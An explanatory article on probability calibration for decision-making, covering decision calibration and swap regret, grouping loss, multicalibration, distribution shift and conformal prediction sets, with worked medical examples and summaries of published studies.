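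A model can be decision-calibrated for a small set of decision-makers but not for a larger one. Hu and Wu's model, with its scores of 0.4 and 0.6, is decision-calibrated for a set that contains only the doctor with a threshold of 0.3. She treats everyone and correctly expects half of her patients to be ill. She would do better to treat only patients who score 0.6, but this loss doesn't count against the model because the set contains no other rule to compare with hers. Adding a doctor with a threshold of 0.5 brings in that better rule, so the model is no longer decision-calibrated. The model also fails for the second doctor herself, who makes the best possible decisions but expects 60% of them to be right when 80% are.

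Zhao and colleagues show that if users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed for decision calibration grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and classes. In their tests on skin lesions and ImageNet photographs, their correction led to better decisions than existing methods did. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) argues, however, that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, even with only two actions.

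*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) later strengthens the definition. It groups cases by the action the user takes and requires the predictions to correctly estimate, within each group, the average loss of every available action, including those she did not take. Unlike the original definition, this guarantees that she cannot reduce her average loss by replacing one action with another in every case where she takes the first.

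This literature also calls that guarantee "no swap regret", but it is weaker than the version based on remapping scores. It holds for the doctor with a threshold of 0.3, since switching from treating everyone to treating nobody would make her worse off. She would gain only by distinguishing the two scores. The two versions are equivalent when they must hold for every possible decision, because some users take a different action for every score.

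### Estimating the loss from data

The CDL measured on a sample can stay large, however big the sample, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Practically every score in a sample is different, so with hindsight one can remap each score to 1 if the event happened and to 0 if it did not. For a user whose payoff depends on squared error, this remapping appears to gain at least 1/9, although the true swap regret is zero. No measure can both limit the swap regret of everyone who acts on exact scores and shrink to zero on ever larger samples from a calibrated model.

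The measure that Rossellini and colleagues propose limits the gain only from remappings that preserve the order of the scores, so it would not cover a user who needs to read 0.7 as 0.9 and 0.8 as 0.6. *Testable and Actionable Calibration* allows every remapping but has the user round each score to a grid before acting on it, so that many cases share the same value. Its new measure, SCDL, uses a grid that balances the error from rounding against the calibration error that remains. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a user who rounds as instructed has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL.

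The error in estimating SCDL shrinks with the square root of the sample size, apart from a logarithmic factor, while the error for binned ECE with the same kind of rounding shrinks only with the cube root. The logarithmic factor could cancel this advantage in samples of ordinary size, but in the paper's experiments SCDL also varied least from sample to sample in most settings. SCDL still tracked swap regret when the best remapping changed the order of the scores, unlike Rossellini and colleagues' measure. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* claims that its measure, rankECE, is also reliable to estimate and useful for decisions.

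Adding random noise can also repair forecasts like the earlier 50.01% and 49.99% chances of rain. Hartline and colleagues show that the noise reduces both ECE and the CDL to about the square root of the distance to calibration. That distance was 0.0001 in the rain example, so the loss would be on the order of 0.01.

### When the guarantee's assumptions fail

The guarantee assumes that the user knows her payoffs. Perez-Lebel and colleagues remark that defining them is a task in itself. Mistakes in the payoffs can cause losses as large as those from miscalibration. If the doctor for whom the gain is 7 and the harm is 3 believes that both are 5, she uses a threshold of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and doesn't treat patients with a perfectly calibrated score of 0.4. She loses 10 × |0.4 − 0.3| = 1 on each of them, as much as she lost on each patient at 0.4 in Hu and Wu's example.

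Zhao and colleagues also assume that payoffs do not depend on anything else about the case. If treatment is more dangerous for frail patients, the doctor needs a higher threshold for them, and calibration over all patients does not ensure that the scores are calibrated for the frail ones. More generally, the guarantee applies only to comparisons between rules that use the score alone. A doctor who also examines the patient may do better by departing from the score-based rule, and correcting the scores does not remove the regret from following that rule.

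A further assumption is that the provider has no interests of its own. Forecasters A and B were both perfectly calibrated, so a provider who can produce B's forecasts can choose how much to reveal. Suppose a company sells the treatment and knows that the doctor treats at scores of 0.6 and above, because for her the gain is 4 and the harm is 6. The company assigns 0.6 to all 50 patients whom B puts at 90% and to 30 picked at random from the 50 whom B puts at 10%. It leaves the other 20 at 0.1. On average, 45 + 3 = 48 of the 80 patients at 0.6 are ill, which is exactly 60%.

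| Forecasts | Patients treated | Ill patients treated | Healthy patients treated | Doctor's total gain | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's | 50 | 45 | 5 | 45 × 4 − 5 × 6 = 150 | 0.09 |
| The company's | 80 | 48 | 32 | 48 × 4 − 32 × 6 = 0 | 0.21 |

The company's forecasts are calibrated, and no remapping of them would help the doctor. But she now treats 30 more patients and is no better off than if she treated nobody.

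Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, study this kind of influence in general. They use a model that economists call Bayesian persuasion, in which one party chooses what to reveal in order to influence another's action. Their algorithm searches a class of decision-calibrated predictors for the one that best serves the provider. Users who act on its predictions have little or no swap regret over their actions. The algorithm learns from a limited sample, and with a single user the provider does about as well as it would if it knew the true probabilities and used the same class of predictors. The provider must know the users' payoffs. Its aims may be benign, as when a government agency issues forecasts of growing conditions that lead farmers to plant a wider variety of crops.

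Comparing Brier scores would expose the company, but checking calibration would not. To make the comparison, the doctor would need forecasts for the same patients from B or another good model. Her only clue is that the higher score the company gives patients exactly equals her threshold, where the expected gain from treating a patient is zero.

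## What does calibration on average leave out?

A doctor who follows a calibrated score is using the best rule that depends on the score alone. She may still make the wrong choice for many of her patients, because people with the same score can have different risks.

Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of illness, and 20 of them are ill. The score is calibrated. Treating an ill patient does 7 units of good and treating a healthy one does 3 units of harm, so the doctor's decision threshold is a 30% risk and she treats nobody. But the model doesn't use a blood test that was normal for 50 of the patients, none of whom is ill, and abnormal for the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. Patients with an abnormal result have a 40% risk, which is above her threshold, so she should have treated all 50.

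### Grouping loss

Grouping loss is the error that remains when cases with different true probabilities receive the same calibrated score. For squared error, it is the variance of the true probabilities among those cases. Here a patient's true probability means the rate of illness among patients with the same test result, either 0 or 0.4. Both rates are 0.2 from the average of 0.2, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04.

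Measures of calibration error cannot detect this loss. ECE is zero for these patients, and no remapping of the score would help the doctor, because all 100 patients have the same one. The Brier score does include the loss, but mixes it with something else. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, gives a decomposition that separates the two:

Brier score = calibration error + grouping loss + irreducible loss

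The irreducible loss is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. That product is 0 for patients with a normal result and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the others, so the average is 0.12. The Brier score is therefore 0 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. Murphy's formula gives the same total using only the scores and outcomes, but it does not separate out the 0.04 that a model with access to the blood test could remove.

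Tasche credits the term "grouping loss" to a 2014 paper by Kull and Flach, and suggests that "information gap loss" would also fit. The loss often arises because developers first train a model to produce a score and then calibrate that score. Calibrating one number is much easier than estimating a probability from dozens of features, but it cannot recover information lost in producing the score. Tasche shows that this two-step approach risks losing accuracy unless the score ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities.

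### What grouping loss costs

We can measure the loss by comparing the doctor with an oracle, an imaginary decision-maker who knows each patient's true probability. The oracle treats the 50 patients with an abnormal result. Treating the 20 who are ill brings a gain of 20 × 7 = 140, and treating the 30 who are healthy brings a harm of 30 × 3 = 90. The oracle is ahead by 50, or 0.5 per patient. Perez-Lebel and colleagues express regret in units of the gain plus the harm, here 10, so the doctor's regret is 0.05, none of which comes from miscalibration.

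The same grouping loss would cost another doctor nothing. If her threshold were 0.5, both groups would fall below it, and she would be right to treat nobody. The regret depends on which side of the threshold the true probabilities lie, and the variance does not fully determine that. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore derive a lower and an upper bound. If c is the observed rate at a given score, t the threshold and GL the grouping loss, the bounds are:

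lower bound = GL − V, or 0 if V is larger than GL

upper bound = ½ × (√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|)

V is the largest variance possible without any regret. It equals c(t − c) when c is below the threshold and (1 − c)(c − t) otherwise. In the example, V is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The variance has this value if a third of the patients have no risk and two-thirds have a risk of exactly 0.3, where treating and not treating are equally good. The actual variance is 0.04, so some patients must be above the threshold, and the regret is at least 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02. The upper bound is ½ × (√0.05 − 0.1), or about 0.06. The doctor's regret of 0.05 is between the two bounds.

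Both extremes are possible for 100 patients with the same average risk and almost the same variance. If 40 patients had no risk, 57 had a risk of 30% and 3 were certain to be ill, the regret would be about 0.02, because only the last 3 would be worse off untreated. If 72 patients had a risk of 8% and 28 had a risk of 52%, the regret would be about 0.06.

Grouping loss (GL) matters most when the observed rate is close to the threshold, because even a small spread in patients' true risks can then put some of them on the other side of the threshold. When the observed rate equals the threshold, the regret is at least GL and at most half the square root of GL. By contrast, when a miscalibrated score leads to the wrong action, the regret grows with the distance between the observed rate and the threshold.

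Using the bounds requires an estimate of the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide cases with similar scores into regions according to their features and compare the outcome rates. Regions based on the blood test would show rates of 0% and 40%. Regions based on the day of admission would probably all show about 20%, and the estimated loss would be close to zero. The method detects only differences between its regions, so a low estimate is weak evidence that the patients have similar risks.

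### When is recalibration enough?

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested these estimates on hate-speech detection, where a platform damages its reputation if it misses hate speech and loses content and users if it flags harmless posts. They applied six pretrained models to 14 datasets, with 11 decision thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99, and measured how much nine kinds of correction improved the payoff.

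Five of the nine only recalibrated the score. The other four could also reduce grouping loss:

- Fine-tuning retrained the last layer of the model on the new dataset.
- Stacking trained a second model on the first model's internal representation of the text together with its score. One version used random forests and another used boosted trees.
- Grouping Loss Adaptative Recalibration (GLAR) replaced each score with the observed rate among cases that had the same score and fell in the same region. In the hospital example, regions based on the blood test would turn 20% into 0% or 40%.

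The estimated regret from miscalibration predicted the gain from isotonic regression well, with a squared correlation of 0.88. ECE and similar measures predicted it very poorly, because a miscalibrated score causes no regret when it falls on the right side of the threshold. Recalibration was enough where miscalibration accounted for most of the estimated regret. More elaborate recalibration methods gave no further improvement, and isotonic regression gave larger gains than the other four methods.

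The other corrections tended to add more to the gain from recalibration where the estimated regret from grouping loss was high. This estimate had a squared correlation of about 0.5 with the extra gain, compared with at most 0.1 for the Brier score and the calibration measures. The sum of the two regret estimates predicted the total gain from fine-tuning with a squared correlation of 0.83.

Fine-tuning and stacking gave the largest gains, but stacking with boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression. GLAR took much less computing time and gained less. The estimates can therefore help a developer decide whether computationally intensive retraining is worthwhile. But they are rough, since a squared correlation of 0.5 leaves half the variation unexplained. All 14 datasets also concern the same kind of task.

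### How multicalibration works

GLAR needs only one pass because its regions do not overlap. Groups of people usually overlap, since a patient can be female, over 60 and diabetic. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, even if the groups overlap.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a protection against discrimination. They describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the community's average, the predictions are calibrated for the group as a whole, but the community's creditworthy members cannot get a loan. Calibration for smaller groups within the community would help them, provided that the available data can identify those groups. The list of groups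 to calibrate for may be very long and could, for example, contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

Their algorithm looks for a group with a wrong average, corrects it and looks again:

1. Start with a prediction for every case. The original version starts at 50%, but the scores of an existing model also work.
2. Divide the range of predictions into narrow intervals. For each group and interval, compare the average prediction with the observed rate among the group's members in that interval, leaving out sets that are too small.
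3. If the gap is larger than a chosen tolerance, shift all the predictions in that set by the gap.
4. Repeat until no gap exceeds the tolerance. Then give all cases in the same interval their average prediction.

Suppose the list for the 100 patients contains two groups, "everyone" and "abnormal blood test". The average prediction for everyone is already right. The patients with an abnormal result have a prediction of 20%, but 40% of them are ill, so the algorithm raises their predictions to 40%. When it checks "everyone" again, the patients still at 20% are those with a normal result. None of them is ill, so it lowers their predictions to 0%.

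The example also shows why the algorithm stops. At the start, the squared distances between the predictions and the true probabilities add up to 100 × 0.04 = 4. The first correction reduces the total to 2 and the second to 0. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that every correction reduces this total by at least a fixed amount, so the number of corrections is limited. For the same reason, multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. They show that any model can be multicalibrated while raising its squared error by less than six times the tolerance.

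When groups overlap, a correction for one can undo a correction for another. Raising the predictions for women also raises them for women over 60, which may spoil the calibration of the over-60s. The order of the corrections therefore matters when they are applied to a new patient. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes an implementation that saves the corrections in a list and applies them one at a time to each new case. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes the practical difficulty that these algorithms have to round the predictions to a limited set of values at every step.

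The algorithm can also need a great deal of data. The number of cases that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where α is the tolerance and γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Squaring the number of groups only doubles the requirement, and halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. One reason for the high cost is that each correction changes which sets the algorithm examines next. If it keeps returning to the same data, it may start correcting chance patterns. The proof limits this risk with methods from differential privacy, a field that develops ways to learn from data without revealing much about any one person.

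Multicalibration reduces grouping loss only where the listed groups differ in risk. If the list contained only sex and age groups, and the blood test were unrelated to both, a score of 20% for all 100 patients would be calibrated in every group. The doctor would still have a regret of 0.05.

### Does it improve well-trained models?

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) compared multicalibration with ordinary training and standard recalibration. They used five tabular, two text and two image datasets, and defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. For data about people, they based the groups on attributes such as race, sex and age. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and used SmoothECE to measure the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group.

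The table gives four of their results. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending, Civil Comments contains online comments that may be toxic, and Amazon Polarity contains product reviews. The last column covers a newer family of algorithms that Haghtalab and colleagues proposed in 2023.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary training | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration | Newer multicalibration |
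|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, MEPS | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 | 0.076 |
| Naive Bayes, MEPS | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 | 0.155 |
| DistilBERT, Civil Comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon Polarity | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.081 |

On tabular data, multicalibration usually did not significantly improve simple neural networks. The clearest exception was a set of mortgage applications, where it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for several kinds of model. The best setting for the neural network, however, lowered its accuracy by about two percentage points. Models that were poorly calibrated to begin with, such as naive Bayes, improved a lot, but isotonic regression often improved them nearly as much.

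Multicalibration was more useful for text and images. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression did so in four, and on Civil Comments it beat both multicalibration algorithms without using group information.

Ordinary training can produce calibration within groups even when nothing in the training explicitly requires it. Training minimises a loss such as log loss. If a model consistently underestimates risk for a group that its inputs identify, correcting the error lowers the loss, so training tends to remove it. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work that supports this explanation, but note that some of the proofs assume an idealised training process.

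Data used for the correction is also unavailable for training. On MEPS, the original algorithm produced the same worst-group error and the same accuracy, 83.5%, for all six kinds of model, possibly because its best setting reserved all the data for the correction, so the underlying model no longer mattered. Without the correction, the neural network had an accuracy of 86.4%.

These results seem less favourable than those for GLAR, but the two teams studied different questions. Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied models that others had trained to new datasets, so training could not have removed errors specific to those datasets. They also chose regions that explained differences in outcome rates, and measured the effect on payoffs. Hansen and colleagues mostly trained or fine-tuned their models on the data they studied, and chose groups for reasons of fairness. A low error in all of those groups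 does not rule out a large grouping loss within them.

Hansen and colleagues recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group. The multicalibration algorithms were sensitive to their settings, and finding good settings took one to two hours for a single tabular model with 100,000 calibration cases. The researchers used no group smaller than 0.5% of the data, because the algorithms tend to overfit groups with few cases.

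### A different hospital

Grouping loss also makes calibration fragile. Suppose a second hospital starts to use the model, and 80 of every 100 patients with a score of 20% have an abnormal blood test. The risk for each test result is the same as before, but the overall rate is now 0.8 × 40% = 32%, so the score is no longer calibrated. The doctor still treats nobody, although treating everyone would now be better.

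Her regret against the oracle rises from 0.05 to 0.08, because 80 out of 100 patients now miss a treatment worth 0.1 to each of them. Recalibrating the score to 32% would only lower her regret to 0.06, because she would then treat everyone, including the 20 patients with no risk. The variance of the true probabilities has fallen from 0.04 to about 0.026, but it now causes more regret because the observed rate is much closer to her threshold.

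A model that used the blood test and gave scores of 0% and 40% would stay calibrated in both hospitals. More generally, a model stays calibrated when the mix of patients changes if it is calibrated within each group whose share changes. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* lists robustness to such shifts among the uses of multicalibration. But the model can lose its calibration if the risk within a group changes, for instance because the second hospital's laboratory uses a lower cut-off for "abnormal".

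According to *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021), a significant shift may require further correction. At the new hospital, that would need outcomes from its own patients. A sample of 100 patients with 32 ill would be strong evidence that 20% is wrong, but it would not show whether the true rate is above 30%, which the doctor needs to know. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take about 2,200 patients.

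A correction learned in the old setting can also do harm in the new one. In tests by Hekler and colleagues, temperature scaling did harm on heavily corrupted images. The inputs had changed in those tests, not just the mix of cases, so knowing the groups in advance might not have helped.

Developers sometimes train one model to perform acceptably in several settings at once. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) prove in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that a model with the lowest possible worst-case loss can still have unequal calibration errors across those settings. In the example of the two hospitals, a model that sees neither the blood test nor the hospital's name must give the same score in both, although the true rates are 20% and 32%. Its expected Brier score is worse in the second hospital whichever of the two rates it reports, so a score of 32% minimises the worst case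 but is too high for the first hospital.

That choice is calibrated for the second hospital but off by 12 percentage points for the first. It also leads to worse decisions than keeping a score of 20%. Doctors at the first hospital would treat everyone with a score of 32%, though only 20% of them are ill, and their regret from miscalibration would be 0.1. If the model had kept its score of 20%, this regret would have been only 0.02 for doctors at the second hospital. Letting the model use the hospital as an input would solve the problem in this case.

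### Does a patient have one true probability?

So far, a patient's "true" risk has meant the rate among patients with the same blood test result. But she belongs to many other groups, and each may have a different rate. Suppose her result is abnormal. The rate is 20% among the 100 patients with her score and 40% among the 50 with her test result. A second test might divide those 50 into 25 patients with a risk of 80% and 25 with no risk. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such groups the reference-class problem.

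One response is that every patient has her own real probability, which the groups only approximate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take this approach, modeling each outcome as a separate random draw. Dawid's doubts about a "true" probability of rain next Tuesday apply here too. The group of patients identical to her in every relevant respect might contain only her, and its observed rate would then be 0% or 100%.

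The formulas do not require an answer. Tasche defines the true probability relative to the information that is observable when someone has to make the prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues likewise define it given all the information available to the algorithm. Grouping loss then compares two sets of information, the features and the score. Adding more features changes its size:

| Information the oracle has | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Doctor's regret |
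|---|---|---|---|
| The score only | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| The blood test | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Both tests | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| The outcome itself | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 |

The model, the patients and the doctor's decisions are the same in every row, and the two losses always add up to the Brier score of 0.16. Only the standard of comparison changes, so a figure for grouping loss or for regret against an oracle means little without a list of the features the oracle may use.

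The last row is a poor standard because nobody can know the outcome in advance. Hansen and colleagues make a similar point about multicalibration. For almost any imperfect model, one can define a group in which it fails, such as all the cases it got wrong, but calibration for that group might require perfect predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in one city and 20% in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecaster unfairly gave her sunny days a higher chance of rain than the other city's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have identified those days beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that an algorithm could efficiently identify from the data.

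Each additional feature leaves fewer patients in each group, which makes the estimated rates less reliable. If the rates were known exactly, using more features could never make the best decision worse. The 40% risk in the example was estimated from a group of 50 patients, 20 of whom were ill. If the true rate were 30%, the doctor's threshold, a group of that size would contain 20 or more ill patients about one time in twelve.

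## What do prediction sets promise, and do they help users?

In the examples so far, patients were either ill or healthy, so each forecast needed only one probability. A doctor diagnosing a rash from a photograph has to choose among dozens of conditions, and calibrating all their probabilities takes far more data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, gives a weaker guarantee that is easier to achieve. It turns a model's output into a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer.

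### How to build a set

The common version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained model and a separate calibration set, as post-hoc calibration does. Suppose a hospital has 99 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage.

1. Score each case by how badly the model's output fits the true answer. A simple score is one minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. If the model gave eczema 0.7 and the patient had eczema, the score is 0.3.
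2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Multiply the number of cases plus one by the target coverage, and round up to get a position in the list. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the 90th lowest score is the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new patient, work out the score that each possible answer would have if it were true. Include every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold, which here means every condition with a probability of at least 0.15.

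If a model assigns a patient probabilities of 60% for eczema, 30% for psoriasis and 10% for melanoma, the prediction set is {eczema, psoriasis}. If it assigns 95% to eczema, the set is {eczema} alone, so a larger set indicates a more uncertain prediction.

The new patient's set contains her true condition exactly when that condition's score is no higher than the threshold. If she comes from the same source as the calibration cases, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This 90% coverage holds however good or bad the model is, but a poor model produces larger sets. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the list has no score at the required position, so the set includes every possible condition.

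The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition, but it fails if the calibration cases come from one hospital and the new case comes from another with a different mix of patients. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes extensions that reweight the calibration cases or adjust the threshold as new outcomes arrive, but these require either knowing how the population has changed or continuing to observe outcomes.

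The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. With 99 cases, the hospital's actual coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. With a hundred times as many cases, the difference would be about 0.3 points.

### Coverage is an average over patients

Suppose the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the population, and for 70% of everyone else. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the hospital's 90% target. But a patient in the smaller group has a 30% chance of getting a set that omits her condition.

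Statisticians call the overall figure marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is stricter, because it requires the stated rate for patients with any given combination of features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could have 95% marginal coverage and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if those patients make up no more than 5% of the total. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

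Conditional coverage would solve the problem, but Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that no method can guarantee it for every possible population without making its sets uselessly large. Suppose the features include exact measurements, so that no two patients are identical. Even if every past patient who resembled the new one had eczema, the data cannot rule out that patients exactly like her have something else, unless we assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. A method that guarantees 90% conditional coverage therefore has to include each possible condition at least 90% of the time. It could do this by listing every condition for a random 90% of patients and none for the rest, but these sets would tell the doctor nothing about which condition a patient has.

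One compromise is to require 95% coverage only in groups that contain at least a tenth of all patients. Ordinary conformal prediction with 99.5% marginal coverage achieves this. The sets then miss the truth for 0.5% of patients, and even if all of these patients belonged to one group of the minimum size, they would make up only 5% of it. But sets with 99.5% coverage are usually much larger than sets with 95% coverage. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if the guarantee has to hold for every group of at least that size, however it is defined.

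The hospital can do better for groups that it names in advance. If the groups do not overlap, it can run the procedure separately in each. In the example above, the smaller group would get a higher threshold and larger sets, and its coverage would rise from 70% to 90%. The larger group would get smaller sets, and its coverage would fall from 95% to 90%. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a threshold for each group and give each patient the highest threshold of any group she belongs to.

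As with multicalibration, a richer list of groups needs more data. Suppose the list contains every possible group of patients whose measurements are close to one another. With a few measurements and many patients, the ranges can be nearly as narrow as the underlying model allows. With 100 patients and more than 200 measurements on each, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee is no easier to meet than the guarantee for all groups. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still describes these limits as fundamental. One of the workarounds it lists adds an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

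### What should a user do with a set?

Suppose a doctor can prescribe a cream or refer the patient to a specialist, with these payoffs:

| Action | Patient has eczema | Patient has melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe cream | 10 | 0 |
| Refer | 6 | 9 |

If she had a calibrated probability of melanoma, she would refer the patient if it exceeded 4/13, or about 31%. She cannot tell from the set {eczema, melanoma} whether the probability is above that threshold, because the model's probability for melanoma could be 20% or 80%.

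Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, argue that sets are the right report for a user who wants the highest payoff she can count on with a probability of, say, 90%, rather than the highest average payoff. She finds each action's worst payoff among the answers in the set and chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. For {eczema, melanoma}, the worst payoff is 0 for the cream and 6 for referral, so she refers the patient. For {eczema} alone, she prescribes the cream and counts on a payoff of 10. Since 90% of sets contain the true answer, she gets at least the payoff she counted on in at least 90% of cases.

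Kiyani and colleagues prove two results about this rule. First, if the user knows only the set and its marginal coverage, no other rule gives her a better guarantee across all the populations that fit what she knows. Second, even a risk-averse user who knew every true probability could carry out her best policy by applying the rule to suitably designed sets, which is more surprising because a set leaves out so much information.

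The best sets, however, depend on the user's payoffs, and a single cut-off on a score, as in step 3, generally does not produce them. The Risk-Averse Calibration algorithm therefore builds sets for a particular user's payoffs. A hospital that gives all its doctors the same sets keeps the first guarantee but not the second.

Caution can also lower the average payoff. If the chance of melanoma is 20%, the average payoff is 8 for the cream and 6.6 for referral, so the risk-averse doctor gives up 1.4 by choosing referral.

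A more serious problem is that her goal doesn't depend on how bad the remaining 10% of outcomes are. Suppose that prescribing cream for a melanoma has a payoff of −100. A doctor who maximises her average payoff would now refer any patient with a melanoma risk above about 3.5%. But with the cut-off of 0.15, a patient with a 10% risk gets a set without melanoma, and a doctor who considers only the conditions in the set prescribes the cream. The cream's average payoff for this patient is −1, compared with 6.3 for referral. Standard sets can therefore mislead a cautious user about a rare and deadly condition.

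Hullman and colleagues argue that the best use of a prediction set is not well defined for users who want the highest average payoff. They imagine three conditions, A, B and C, with base rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and a user who sees the set {B, C} with 95% coverage. She might divide the 95% between B and C in proportion to their base rates, which gives B about 63% and C about 32%. But the 95% is an average over all sets and may be wrong for this one. She might also treat B and C as equally likely and ignore A. With a record of past sets and outcomes, she could look up how often each condition was true when this set appeared, but if there are many possible sets, she will find few examples of each.

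Other uses of prediction sets don't require probabilities. Hullman and colleagues mention interviews in which clinicians described using sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to identify patients who should stay in hospital. A short list also saves users effort when there are a thousand possible answers.

### Do sets make people more accurate?

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 paid participants, using an analysis plan fixed in advance. Each participant did one of three tasks: recognise an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, name the emotion in an online comment, or classify a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage,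 which the researchers told the participants. Nobody saw the model's probabilities or its ranking of the answers.

The last two columns of the table give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, measured in standard deviations of the participants' accuracy.

| Task | Model alone | Coverage of conformal sets | Average set size | Gain over no help | Gain over three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
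| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. Conformal sets are smaller on average than lists of three, and their size varies with the model's uncertainty. The trial cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The benefit was greatest when the set held a single answer, which is the model's prediction with a sign that the model is confident. Sets clearly saved time only when people were classifying names.

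Accuracy also improved less than it would have if people had adopted the model's top answer, except in the objects task, which used photographs. In the emotions task, participants with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model. In the objects task, person and model together did better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance, but the model still made people less accurate on objects that it recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets.

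*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports less favourable results from a harder task. The researchers asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each from ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible labels. Participants saw either no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a target coverage of 95%. Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary, and the researchers had badly corrupted the other 12 with blur, snow or frost.

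On ordinary photographs, people with conformal sets were no more accurate than people with the other two displays, and in some comparisons they were less accurate. The sets varied greatly in size, with at most one label for about 14,000 of 25,000 ordinary images and more than 100 labels for nearly 1,200. On corrupted photographs, where the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with the other displays, especially when the sets were small.

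The coverage guarantee does not ensure this advantage on unusual images, because the calibration set contained only clean ones. The sets happened to keep good coverage by growing much larger, and a different model or kind of corruption might change the result. Participants did not seem to notice the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues asked them how much they would pay for the display they had used, the amounts were about the same for all three displays, and if anything lower for sets.

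The two trials conflict less than they seem to. Cresswell and colleagues compared conformal sets with lists that didn't show the model's confidence, while Zhang and colleagues compared them with lists that included probabilities, which were well calibrated on ordinary images. The evidence therefore suggests that sets help people who would otherwise have no measure of uncertainty for each case, but it doesn't show that sets are better than a calibrated probability.

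### Making people choose from the set

Participants in both trials could ignore the set, so they had to judge when to rely on it. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed removing that judgment by requiring users to choose an answer from the set.

Suppose a user working alone gets 750 of 1,000 cases right. The system then gives her sets to choose from with 95% coverage, so she is certain to be wrong in 50 cases. In the other 950, she has fewer wrong answers to consider and gets 810 right. Smaller sets would make her choice easier but would leave out the right answer more often. Her accuracy is highest at some level of coverage, which need not be 90% or 95%.

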